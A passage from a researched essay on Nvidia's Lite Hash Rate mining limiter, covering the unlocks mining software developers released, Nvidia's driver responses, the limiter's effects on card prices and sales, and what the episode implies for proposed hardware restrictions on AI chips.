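This lasted only a few days. Around 10 May, NBMiner's developers released a test version, 41.4, with a 90% unlock for LHR v3. One owner of an RTX 3080 12GB reported on GitHub getting about 64 MH/s with another program, 74 with NBMiner 41.3 and 101 with version 41.4, but had been running the new version for only an hour.

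NiceHash released its own 90% unlock on 19 May, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). The unlock required driver 512.15 or newer. NiceHash estimated about 30 MH/s for the RTX 3050 and 104 MH/s for the RTX 3080 12GB, both with tuned settings. If 104 MH/s is 90% of the RTX 3080 12GB's full speed, the full speed is about 116 MH/s, and the 101 MH/s that the NBMiner user saw is about 87% of it.

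Tom's Hardware covered NiceHash's release as a new achievement, but a reader replied that NBMiner 41.5 had offered the same unlock for more than a week. Neither team explained what happened to the last 10%. But the revised limiter clearly differed in some way, because a later NBMiner release had two unlock modes and only one worked on LHR v3 cards.

### Whether the stolen code made the unlock possible

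Lapsus$ released Nvidia's driver code about ten weeks before NiceHash's announcement, so some people suspected a connection. Programmers had spent nine months improving partial unlocks for LHR v2 cards without disabling the limiter. Soon after the leak, two teams disabled it within two days of each other. Lapsus$ had told developers that the released files were enough to make a bypass, and had advertised one that needed no new firmware. The May unlocks didn't need new firmware either, as far as the release notes show.

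The near-simultaneous releases drew the most comment. Wilson mentions speculation that the two teams had shared information. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* called the timing suspicious and raised the possibility that Nvidia had helped. Neither offers evidence. Nvidia's involvement is particularly hard to believe because its later drivers stopped the unlock from working.

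One day is a short time for NBMiner's developers to work out the method from NiceHash's program and build their own version for two operating systems. After NBMiner released the first partial unlock for LHR v2 cards in 2021, GMiner took a month to match it and lolMiner took more than six weeks. NiceHash and NBMiner may therefore have had a common source in 2022, or NBMiner's developers may have had an unlock nearly ready and released it once NiceHash's was public.

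But the same two teams had released similar software at around the same time well before the theft. NiceHash announced its own 70% unlock in August 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Nicehash*, the same month as NBMiner. Developers in a small, competitive field often work on the same problem, and they can copy or talk to each other without stolen code.

The unlock does not closely match the group's offer either. Lapsus$ advertised a bypass for the GA102 to GA104 chips, while the programs released in May also covered the RTX 3060, which uses a GA106. SemiAnalysis described the group's product as a recompiled driver, but NBMiner and lolMiner worked with Nvidia's own drivers. LHR v3 cards were already part of Nvidia's 2022 range, so the stolen files may well have included the code for their limiter. If programmers were working from those files, it is slightly surprising that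 they took longer to bypass LHR v3 and never did so completely.

The unlock could still be linked to the stolen source code, because programmers who had read the code could have learned how the limiter worked and then written something quite different from what Lapsus$ was selling.

Neither NiceHash nor NBMiner's developers appear to have said publicly whether they used the stolen files. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because developers who used stolen code would have had legal reasons to hide it, and any developers would have wanted to keep their method from Nvidia and from rivals. Comparing the unlocking code in either program with the leaked source code could provide more direct evidence, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The leak may well have helped, but almost the only evidence for this is the timing.

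## Nvidia's driver updates and the owners who declined them

Nvidia could not alter the chips in cards it had already sold. When programmers found a way around the limiter on those cards, the practical fix was a new driver, and each owner decided whether to install it.

### Newer drivers and the partial unlocks

Driver updates were already interfering with partial unlocks in late 2021. A user in the discussion of NBMiner 40.1 wrote that the newest drivers had reduced hash rates by 0.5 to 8 MH/s per card under version 39.7, and that 40.1 did better. In February 2022, Tom's Hardware reported that more recent drivers appeared to have undone NBMiner's gains, with cards like the RTX 3080 Ti back to around 60 MH/s. 2Miners had measured 83 to 85 MH/s on that model with NBMiner 40.1.

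Tom's Hardware mentioned this only in passing and didn't give the driver version or the settings. Nvidia may have targeted the unlocks, or it may have disrupted them by accident while changing something else.

The setback had ended by early May 2022, when lolMiner 1.47 supported every driver in the 510 series and Linux driver 470.103.01, which Nvidia had released on 31 January. Version 1.47 ran most limited cards at 76–78% of full speed, compared with the 71% that 2Miners had measured with version 1.36. Its release notes strongly recommend the newer drivers because the partial unlock was more stable on them. T-Rex 0.25.15 required the 512 series on Windows or the 510 series on Linux.

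Miners did install new drivers, but usually after the developers of their mining software had tested them. The first RTX 3060 was an exception, because lolMiner reached 86% on that card with driver 460.39 or older, and owners on Windows could still use the unrestricted driver 470.05.

### Driver 512.95

On 24 May 2022, 17 days after NiceHash announced its full unlock, Nvidia released Windows driver 512.95. Nvidia's announcement, *HITMAN 3 Game Ready Driver* (Burnes, 2022), presents it as an update for new games and does not mention the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce 512.95 Game Ready Drivers Released* (2022) lists fixes for problems including flickering flags in a racing game and crashes in Adobe Premiere Pro.

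Miners noticed the change within a day. Mui reports in *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* that the YouTuber Juliano Caju ran NBMiner on an RTX 3060 and got 25 MH/s with the new driver, compared with 46 MH/s on a driver that allowed the unlock. That is 54% of full speed, about what the card reaches without a workaround. NBMiner no longer had a partial unlock mode to fall back on.

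Mui gives a wider range of 50–70% for cards on the new driver. The upper end is probably for mining programs that could still partly unlock the cards.

One video of one card is weak evidence, but the unlocks' developers and distributors soon confirmed what it showed. According to the notes for NBMiner 42.2, the unlock stops working from driver 512.95 onwards on Windows. The mining software company Kryptex published a notice with the same warning on 25 May.

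### Going back to an older driver

The notice, Kryptex's *Do not update your Nvidia driver* (2022), also told anyone who had already updated to remove the new driver with DDU, a free uninstaller that also clears leftover files, then install 512.15 and switch on Nvidia's maximum performance mode. Mui told readers that the previous release, 512.77, would also work. Awesome Miner's *LHR unlock for nVidia*, a help page for software that manages mining computers, gives the working range as 512.15 to 512.77 and rules out later drivers such as the 516 series.

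Rolling back to driver 512.15 worked because the new driver apparently left no lasting change on the card. If it had raised a minimum version stored in the chip or the vBIOS, the rollback would not have helped. Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, pointed out that it was easier never to install the update.

NBMiner 42 gave owners more drivers to roll back to. According to NebuTech's release notes, *NBMiner v42.0*, it should unlock cards on all drivers older than the 515 series, but it did not work on that series or newer ones.

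NBMiner's developers had widened the unlock to old drivers before Nvidia released its Windows repair, driver 512.95, on 24 May. In the forum thread *Gigabyte 3060*, a miner was using NBMiner 42.0 on a HiveOS build stamped 23 May, and Kryptex's *Changelog* (2022) shows that the company was already distributing version 42.1 on 24 May. The support for old drivers can look like a response to 512.95 because the notes for version 42.2 list it next to the warning about the new driver.

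lolMiner 1.51, which Kryptex also distributed on 24 May, extended its full unlock to the 470 and 472 driver series. T-Rex followed in version 0.26.5, according to the Telegram channel msOS & Windows.

NBMiner 42.0 had a bug that made it look just as if Nvidia had repaired the limiter. The miner in the *Gigabyte 3060* thread had two RTX 3080 cards that ran well and an RTX 3060 that would not go above 26 MH/s. Going back to NBMiner 41.5 with the same driver returned the 3060 to more than 48 MH/s, and version 42.1 fixed the bug.

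### The same sequence on Linux

The choice was less obvious for Linux owners because Nvidia was updating two series of drivers at once, so a higher version number did not always mean a newer driver. The Linux dates below come from Nvidia's list of releases, and the results come from the release notes and forum reports about the unlocks.

| Driver | System | Released in 2022 | Full unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
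| 510.60.02 | Linux | 22 March | Works |
| 510.68.02 | Linux | 26 April | Works |
| 515.43.04 beta | Linux | 11 May | Fails |
| 510.73.05 | Linux | 16 May | Works |
| 512.95 | Windows | 24 May | Fails |
| 515.48.07 | Linux | 31 May | Fails |
| 510.85.02 | Linux | 2 August | Fails |
| 520.56.06 | Linux | 12 October | Not needed, no limiter |
| 522.25 | Windows | 12 October | Not needed, no limiter |

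The first driver to stop the unlock was therefore a Linux beta, released almost two weeks before 512.95. When NBMiner's developers excluded the 515 series from version 42.0, that beta was the only 515 driver Nvidia had published. The beta came out three days after NBMiner 41.0 and four days after NiceHash's announcement, which is very little time to study a bypass and release a fix. Nvidia may have changed this part of the driver earlier, for unrelated reasons or because it knew what Lapsus$ had stolen in February.

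The change in driver 510.85.02 looks more deliberate, because three earlier releases in the 510 series had worked with the unlock and this one did not. Nvidia's release notes for data centre cards, *Version 510.85.02(Linux)/513.46(Windows)* (2022), confirm the date of 2 August. Nvidia does not seem to have explained the change publicly.

HiveOS users could install this driver by accident, since it was the newest one the system offered. In the thread *Latest nvidia driver reinstated lhr lock*, the owner of an RTX 3060 reported that the card dropped to 26 MH/s after an update. Changing the overclocking settings did not help, but going back to driver 510.68 brought the card to 49 MH/s. Another miner lost half the hash rate after an update and had to restore an older version of the whole operating system, according to the thread *New Nvidia Driver*.

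On 9 August, a week after the release, HiveOS's developer, Hiveon, told users to add a "stable" switch to the update command, which would install 510.73.05 instead. In October, a user posted a list of available drivers in the thread *520.56.06 driver*. It has 20 versions going back to 460.39, none of them from the 515 series. On many mining farms, then, Hiveon had already filtered out most of the drivers that restored the limit.

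### What would have made an update binding

Miners who ignored driver 512.95 lost nothing they needed for mining. To force the update, Nvidia would have had to disable the old driver or make it perform worse.

Nvidia could have made cards refuse old drivers, as it did with the reissued RTX 3060. On cards already in use, though, an update would have had to write the new minimum driver version into the chip or the firmware. That would have stopped people who installed 512.95 from going back to an older driver, but it would not have affected miners who never installed the update.

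If the card had blocked older drivers, ordinary owners could not have fixed a bad update in the usual way, by reinstalling an earlier driver, and would have had to wait for Nvidia to fix each problem. A reader of GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA driver 515.57 and Vulkan beta 515.49.06 out now* (2022) went back from 515 to 510 because several games would not load. In the flight simulator thread *New nvidia driver 522.25*, a player went back to 516.94 after getting an error message with 517.48. HotHardware's *TESTED* (2022) lists known problems in driver 522.25, including lower performance in one edition of Minecraft on RTX 30 cards and possible crashes on a Dell laptop.

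An online check could have limited mining by owners who declined updates, but only if Nvidia had built it into the cards before selling them. Each card would start in a restricted state and stay there until it received a signed message from Nvidia confirming that its driver was still approved. The card would have to enforce this itself, because older drivers would lack a check added to the driver, and a program with administrator rights might disable it in newer ones.

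The restriction would also have to slow games and other work if the flaw was in the part of the driver that applied the limit, because the card could not rely on that part to slow only mining. A gamer with no internet connection would then have a slow card, and so would everyone else if Nvidia's server failed. Nvidia would have to run the server for as long as people used the cards, and it could tell from the requests when each card was in use.

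An expiring permission would reduce the dependence on a connection. The card could accept a signed permission that lasted, say, 30 days, and ask for another before it ran out. Suppose Nvidia had withdrawn approval from the old drivers on the day it released 512.95, and that the new driver held. The last permissions for an old driver would have expired 30 days later:

17 + 30 = 47 days after NiceHash's announcement

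In reality, owners could use the full unlock for the 131 days until Ethereum mining ended. A shorter permission would have reduced the 47 days further but required more frequent renewals.

The card would also need a clock that its owner could not set back. If the card took the time from the computer, a miner could keep an old permission valid by changing the date. Ordinary owners would suffer if their computers stayed offline longer than the permission lasted, or ran an old operating system for which Nvidia no longer made approved drivers.

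All of these measures would have burdened gamers, the customers the limiter was supposed to help. Nvidia also had less reason to impose that burden because Ethereum was expected to stop using miners within months.

### What miners and gamers needed from a driver

Gamers had reasons to update their drivers. Burnes promised that, at 4K resolution and maximum settings, RTX cards would run Hitman 3 at more than double the frame rate with DLSS, Nvidia's method of producing a sharp image from fewer calculated pixels. Nvidia's October driver improved performance in games that use DirectX 12, Microsoft's system for drawing 3D graphics.

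None of this was useful on a computer that only mined. Ethash stayed the same, so a miner could keep using any driver that let the mining program run at full speed. The mining program needed occasional updates because the DAG kept growing, but those came from the programmers who were defeating the limiter. NBMiner's developers, for example, warned that versions older than 39.5 would run into problems at epoch 520, expected around mid-September 2022.

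Nvidia had more influence when a miner bought another card, because a new model could require a newer driver for the whole computer. The RTX 3060 owner in *Does the NBMiner ethereum -LHR bypass only work with newer versions* had run into this problem. By the time of the full unlock, however, most RTX 30 models were already on sale and worked with drivers that allowed the unlock.

Windows also pushed some miners towards newer drivers. One participant in the *520.56.06 driver* thread was still running 470.05 on many Windows computers in October 2022, 19 months after Nvidia withdrew it, and complained about Windows forcing updates.

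Driver 512.95 probably had the most effect on people who played new games and mined on the same card. Unlike large mining farms, they had to choose between the latest driver and the full hash rate, or keep switching between drivers.

### The end of Ethereum mining and the removal of the limiter

On 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge, Ethereum stopped using proof of work and replaced miners with validators. Validators deposit ether for the right to propose and check blocks, and can lose some of it if they break the rules. They do not compete by making guesses, so a card's hash rate no longer earned anything on Ethereum.

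Four weeks later, Nvidia removed the limiter in Windows driver 522.25 and Linux driver 520.56.06, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*. *GeForce RTX 4090 Game Ready Driver* (Burnes, 2022) announced the Windows version on 12 October for the first card of the next generation. Nvidia did not mention the removal in the release notes, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported. A Reddit user discovered it when an RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s with ethminer, twice its usual rate.

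PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) checked the claim on another RTX 3080 Ti. The testers mined Ethereum Classic, which still used proof of work and had also been slowed by the limiter. Using the program nanominer, the card reached 75 MH/s on driver 516.41 and more than 103 MH/s on 522.25, a gain of about 37%.

The gain is smaller than the Reddit user's mainly because the starting speed was higher. A locked RTX 3080 Ti mines at about 57 MH/s at factory settings, so nanominer was probably already using a partial unlock on the old driver. The final speed is close to the card's memory limit of roughly 108 MH/s at factory settings. *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs* reports that the YouTuber Rapid Mining got 47 MH/s in a separate test of an RTX 3060.

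LHR v2 cards needed no new firmware, so Nvidia could still switch off their limit through the driver, as it had accidentally done on the first RTX 3060 in March 2021.

Miners gained little from the new driver. A moderator in the *520.56.06 driver* thread called the limiter basically a non-issue, because the popular mining programs had long provided a full unlock on drivers 510.60 to 510.73. Only the RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB, where the unlocks stopped at 90%, could gain the remaining 10%. One user with an RTX 3070 Ti found that the new driver used less electricity for the same work and let the mining program start faster, because the program no longer had to deal with the limiter. Others reported trouble with fan control, and the moderators advised most people to stay on the old drivers.

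TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to sell its remaining RTX 30 cards to miners. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, and its figures support that view. At October 2022 prices, a miner needed about 600 MH/s while drawing 300 watts to come close to breaking even on Ethereum Classic, almost six times what the unrestricted RTX 3080 Ti produced.

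## Effects on miners, card prices and Nvidia's sales

The limiter could help gamers only if it made miners buy fewer GeForce cards. Because it slowed mining without stopping it, its effect depended on how much a slower card was still worth to miners.

### How a lower hash rate delays payback

Miners commonly judge a card by how long it takes to earn back its cost:

days to recover the cost = (price − resale value) ÷ (fraction of full speed × full daily revenue − daily power cost)

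Suppose a miner buys a card and later resells it for $600 less. Until then, the card earns $8 a day at full speed, and the miner spends $0.60 a day on electricity for it.

| Speed | Daily income after electricity | Days to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.40 | 81 |
| 70%, partial unlock | $5.00 | 120 |
| 50%, locked | $3.40 | 176 |

Halving the speed more than doubles the wait, because the calculation leaves the electricity cost the same. (A locked card probably uses somewhat less, so 176 days may be slightly too long.)

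A longer payback time puts off miners who expect the price of ether to fall or mining to end soon, but not patient miners, whose locked cards still make $3.40 a day. In effect, the limiter lowers the price that miners are willing to pay. Ignoring resale value, a miner who wants the money back within a fixed time can pay only 46% as much for a locked card as for an unrestricted one, or 68% as much for a card at 70% speed. If a miner would pay $1,500 for the unrestricted card and a gamer would pay $900, the lock lowers the miner's limit to about $690, so the gamer gets the card. A partial unlock raises that limit to about $1,010, so the miner gets it.

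Prices in 2021 were far above what Nvidia had intended. For *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (2022), Linus Wilson collected daily prices from StockX, a resale site that sells only unused cards. The RTX 3080 launched at $699 but averaged $1,661 on StockX between June and September 2021. On 2 September, an unrestricted RTX 3080 earned about $11.75 a day from mining. The payback times below assume electricity costs of $0.60 a day and no resale value.

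| Price paid for an RTX 3080 | Full speed | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $699, launch price | 63 days | 92 days | 133 days |
| $1,661, StockX average | 149 days | 218 days | 315 days |

During the shortage, a miner who bought a card with the limiter at the launch price would have recovered the cost sooner than one who paid the resale price for a card without it.

A locked card bought at the resale price in early September 2021, though, would have taken until July 2022 to pay for itself. Wilson notes that the Ethereum Foundation then expected mining to end in the first half of 2022. Buyers who believed that date had to count on selling the card afterwards to break even.

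### Resale value and CMP sales

Resale value was also the main weakness of CMP cards, Nvidia's separate line for miners. In a hypothetical example, a gaming card and a CMP card both cost $1,000 and earn $8 a day at full speed, but the gaming card later sells for $400 and the CMP card for nothing. The CMP card would recover its cost in 135 days, compared with 176 for a locked gaming card and 120 for a partially unlocked one. Mining software could therefore make the gaming card the better purchase again without restoring its full speed.

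Smith and Cutress thought the fastest CMP card, the 90HX, made financial sense only at around $600, because gaming cards seemed much more efficient.

CMP sales rose for two quarters and then fell sharply. The first figure in the table comes from GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q1 FY22 results*, and the others come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* and *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Gaming revenue includes chips for games consoles.

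| Quarter ended | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2021 | $155 million | $2,760 million |
| 1 August 2021 | $266 million | $3,061 million |
| 31 October 2021 | $105 million | $3,221 million |
| 30 January 2022 | $24 million | $3,420 million |
| Full year | $550 million | $12,462 million |

Nvidia called CMP revenue "nominal" in each of the next two quarters, according to Cryptonewz's *Chipmaker Nvidia's Crypto Mining Chip Revenue Continues to Fall* (2022).

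Cards with the limiter made up over 80% of Nvidia's shipments of RTX 30 GeForce cards in the quarter to August, and nearly all of its desktop shipments by January. Quarterly CMP revenue fell by 91% over the same period. If the limiter had been pushing miners towards CMP cards, CMP sales should have grown as unrestricted GeForce cards ran out.

According to its *Earnings Call Transcript*, Nvidia had forecast $400 million in CMP sales for the quarter to August and blamed the shortfall on lower mining profits. Lower profits are a poor explanation for weak sales that winter, because ether traded above $4,000 in December. Ethereum's total hash rate reached a record of more than a billion MH/s in January 2022, according to Digitalmoneybox's *Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners 'Was Pointless'*. The total does not show which hardware miners were adding, but very little of that hardware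 can have been new CMP cards.

The partial unlocks probably hurt CMP sales, as did the approaching end of Ethereum mining, which would leave the cards almost worthless because they had no display outputs. Nvidia may also have had few CMP cards to sell, if it made them only from chips that had failed the GeForce specification.

### What miners told PCMag

In January 2022, PCMag's Michael Kan asked miners whether the limiter had put them off. NiceHash, whose software partly unlocked the cards, told him that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all".

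Blake Teeter, a miner in Colorado, owned about 95 graphics cards, around 20 of them with the limiter. Butts reports in *NVIDIA's GPU Hash Rate Limiter Deemed Pointless By Cryptocurrency Miners* that Teeter made $4,500 a month after electricity. Another miner, Tim Tarshis, ran about 30 RTX 3060 cards with the limiter at 70 to 74% of full speed. Tarshis said that miners and scalpers kept buying at the same rate as before, and that the limiter did not make the cards cheaper.

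Miners' reasons for buying limited cards fit the payback calculation. Software had recovered most of the lost speed, and the limiter did not affect many other coins, according to Mui's *NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say*. The shortage also left miners with little choice. Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series* reports that one miner bought limited cards because scalpers were "taking everything". A partially unlocked fast card could also outperform a slower card with no limit. At 70% of its full 98 MH/s, an RTX 3080 reaches about 69 MH/s, compared with 62 MH/s for an unrestricted RTX 3070.

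These interviews are good evidence that some miners bought limited cards, but poor evidence of how many the limiter discouraged. The miners Kan named already owned limited cards, so they would not include anyone who had looked at the hash rate in June 2021 and decided not to buy. Teeter's income also comes mostly from cards without the limiter.

NiceHash had an interest in making mining look profitable, because it earns money when people mine through its service and it was promoting its own unlock. It estimated that a limited RTX 3080 made about $125 a month in December 2021. At that rate, the card was worth running for someone who already owned it, but a buyer paying the previous summer's StockX price of $1,661 would have needed more than 13 months to recover the cost without reselling it. Mining was expected to end well before then.

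### How many cards miners bought

In the best-known estimate, the consulting firm Jon Peddie Research calculated that miners and speculators bought 25% of graphics cards from January to March 2021, about 700,000 cards worth $500 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021*. The RTX 3060 was the only limited card at the time and had been on sale for about a month. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* explains that the figure covers only professional miners, not people mining on a gaming computer, and that the model makes some big assumptions.

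The 25% estimate probably refers only to current mid-range and high-end models, the ones that miners and most gamers wanted. It cannot be a share of all graphics cards sold, because the same firm counted 49 million cards for 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. That is about 12 million per quarter, and 700,000 is under 6% of that.

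The $15 billion in the headline is also an estimate, of Ethereum miners' spending over the whole boom. Card sales totaled $51.8 billion in 2021, so miners would have accounted for 29% of that year's spending even if they had spent the full $15 billion that year.

No comparable estimate shows how the share changed once most cards had the limiter. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company did not know what share of its gaming cards miners bought, ForkLog reported, but she expected the limiter to steer large miners towards dedicated mining cards. In its annual results for the year to January 2022, Nvidia wrote that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand, so it could not have measured directly whether the limiter worked.

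### Card prices in 2021 and 2022

When the RTX 3060 went on sale in late February 2021, the average eBay price of an RTX 3080 had just passed $2,000. The RTX 3060 Ti sold for three times its official price and cost more than the faster RTX 3070, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023).

Card prices fell soon after Nvidia announced the wider limit on 18 May. TechPowerUp reported that the Reddit user gregable divided eBay prices by each card's hash rate and found that the average fell from $26 per MH/s on 16 May to $20 a few weeks later. The price of the RTX 3090 fell by 32%, and the prices of the RTX 3080 and 3070 fell by 25%.

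Ether's price was falling at the same time, so the limiter may not deserve the credit. Ether fell from a peak of $4,132 on 11 May to about $1,795 that summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ether's Declining Price Could Be Good News for Enthusiasts Seeking New GPUs*. China was also closing large mining operations, which TechRadar's *Current cryptomining woes mean PC gamers could finally snag a new Nvidia* gave as the likely cause of the fall in cryptocurrency prices.

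Two details suggest that card prices fell because of ether's falling price rather than the limiter. The RTX 3090, which never had a limiter, fell the most in price. In Germany, prices of AMD cards, which had no limiter either, fell along with Nvidia's, according to Windows Central's *Ether prices continue to fall as affordable graphics card prospects improve*. Any miners the limiter pushed towards these unrestricted cards would have raised their prices.

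The effect is hard to measure because the limiter was strongest in this same period, after LHR v2 cards began shipping in late May and before NBMiner's partial unlock arrived in mid-August.

Even so, prices remained high. In Wilson's data, StockX buyers paid between 154% and 257% of the launch price over the summer. The limiter could change who bought a card, but it didn't increase supply, and in August 2021 Nvidia expected shortages to last through 2022, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Q2 Earnings On Booming Gaming Demand*.

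The larger fall came in 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that a price index dropped 40% between December and April, and that average prices fell another 15% in May. NiceHash and NBMiner released their full unlocks also in May. If the limiter had been holding back much demand from miners, removing it should have pushed prices up. Instead, miners were selling cards because cryptocurrency prices had crashed and Ethereum mining had only months left. After mining ended in September, gregable (2022) repeated the eBay comparison in *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* and concluded that the change had "decimated" card prices.

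### How closely card prices followed ether

The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* found that second-hand card prices moved almost in lockstep with ether. Wilson's study tested the link more formally. In his model, the highest bidder for some cards is a miner, and for others it is someone who wants the card for another purpose. Where miners set the price, it equals what they expect to earn:

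C = a × H × E × T

C is the card's price, H its hash rate, E the price of ether, T the time the miner expects to use the card, and a the amount of ether earned per unit of hash rate. Only the cards miners choose should become more expensive when the price of ether rises. Those cards should also be the cheapest per MH/s, because miners would not choose cards that cost more per MH/s.

Wilson then compared daily changes in card prices with daily changes in the price of ether. In the table, the June–September results use 90 days of data and the June–early December results use 184.

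| Card | Price per MH/s, summer 2021 | Card price change per 1% rise in ether, June–September | June–early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $16.97 | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $17.05 | 0.19% | Not significant |
| RTX 3070 | $17.85 | Not significant | Not significant |
| RTX 3090 | $19.05 | Not significant | Not significant |

The prices of the two cheapest cards per MH/s moved with the price of ether, as the model predicts, but only weakly. Under the formula, a 1% rise in ether should raise a mined card's price by 1%, but the observed rise was 0.22%. Ether explained only about 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. Resale prices may take longer than a day to adjust, and gamers were bidding for the same cards.

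Wilson attributes the weaker link in autumn to the approaching end of mining, which shortens T. The limiter could also have contributed, since more of the cards on sale had it by then. The study cannot separate the two explanations because Wilson did not record which cards were limited and calculated the price per MH/s as if all four models ran at full speed.

### Limited and unrestricted cards side by side

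A better test would compare the prices of the same model with and without the limiter on the same day. Ether's price and the chip shortage would affect both versions, so the difference would measure how much the limiter changed what buyers would pay. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a large number of sales, so the evidence is limited to a few scattered observations.

One unnamed board maker wanted to produce as many unrestricted RTX 3070 cards as it could because it thought they would sell for more, and for longer, than limited ones, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA isn't clear with AIBs on making GPUs gimped for crypto mining*. In September 2021, crazyjohnny wrote in *LHR and Scalper Pricing* that limited cards in Romania were closer to their official prices than unrestricted ones, but described the market there as chaotic.

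TechSpot reported that more RTX 3060 Ti cards with the limiter were reaching shops in 2021, some of them cheaper than the slower RTX 3060. RTX 3060 Ti cards under $720 sold out immediately. But TechSpot thought Nvidia was responding to a new AMD card. The RTX 3060 also had a limiter, so the limiter does not explain the price difference.

The most direct price figures are in a forum post by legcramp, apparently from early 2022. An unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti sold for about $900 and a limited one for $800, while the two versions of the RTX 3080 cost the same. If miners had been setting the prices, an unrestricted card should have cost about a third more than one mining at 74% of full speed, but the gap was only 12.5% for the 3060 Ti and zero for the 3080. Miners were probably no longer the highest bidders by then, and gamers had no reason to pay extra for mining speed.

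Some evidence suggests that the limit had a stronger effect at the beginning. In spring 2021, Tom's Hardware expressed surprise that the RTX 3060 had not had a bigger impact on eBay, where about 2,275 RTX 30 cards had sold in ten days. Resellers may have expected less demand from miners for a card with the limit. However, the RTX 3060 was also a new model, and buyers may have preferred faster ones.

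The limiter may well have made some cards a little cheaper for gamers, mainly before the partial unlocks spread. But nothing in these prices suggests that it affected them nearly as much as the falling ether price or the end of mining did.

### Protecting gamers or dividing the market

Nvidia told investors, as it had told gamers, that it added the limiter so that GeForce cards would go to gamers and CMP cards to miners.

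Smith and Cutress offered a more commercial explanation. Nvidia has long made money by selling different versions of similar chips to different groups of customers. Separate mining cards would let it charge miners whatever they would pay without raising prices for gamers, and control how many chips each group received. The limiter supported this strategy by making the cheaper gaming cards less attractive to miners, who would otherwise have had little reason to buy the mining cards.

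The best evidence about Nvidia's motive comes from the previous mining boom. In May 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors in 2017 that mining was a significant factor in the growth of its gaming revenue. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), senior managers launched an earlier line of mining cards, also called CMP, to capture demand from miners while sheltering the gaming business and protecting gamers' supply. Nvidia settled without admitting or denying the findings.

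The order does not cover 2021, but Nvidia used the same product name and much the same plan that year. It probably had both motives again. Protecting gamers was good business, since gaming brought in almost 23 times as much revenue as CMP cards in the year to January 2022. Nvidia also had a new reason to keep mining sales separate, because investors had struggled to tell how much of its earlier growth would last.

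TweakTown took the more cynical view that the limiter was mostly public relations, since Nvidia was still supplying board makers with unrestricted chips while telling gamers that it was acting against miners. However, Nvidia may only have been using up chips it had already made.

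## What the episode implies for restrictions built into AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but smugglers still get some into China. Researchers have therefore proposed building restrictions into the chips, so that after the sale an authority could check a chip's location, withhold its licence or slow it down. As with LHR, the person holding the chip might have the most to gain from defeating the restriction.

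Advocates tend to cite precedents other than LHR. The summary of *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the iPhone's blocking of unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres, and the security modules that some online games use against cheating. It does not mention LHR. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop of security, machine learning and policy researchers, cites Intel On Demand, which sells licences to unlock extra processor features. The research organisation RAND made the same comparison in 2024, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

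Some owners in these examples want the check to work, as Google does with its own chips, while others, such as players who cheat, want it to fail. A blog post by struct (2024) likens the AI proposals to digital rights management, which restricts what buyers can do with films and games. LHR is another case with hostile owners, and it is unusually informative because the value of each bypass is fairly easy to calculate.

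### How the proposed restrictions would work

To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a private key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km at the speed of light, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

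An owner cannot hide a smuggled chip's location from the server by relaying messages through a computer in an approved country, because the detour delays the reply. But an owner who copied the chip's private key could use it in another device at the approved address. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider it essential that owners cannot read the key.

Under a licensing scheme, the chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence from a regulator or the manufacturer. Each licence covers a certain amount of computing. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out.

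Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of small circuits on each chip, called security blocks. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
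3. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and increases the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

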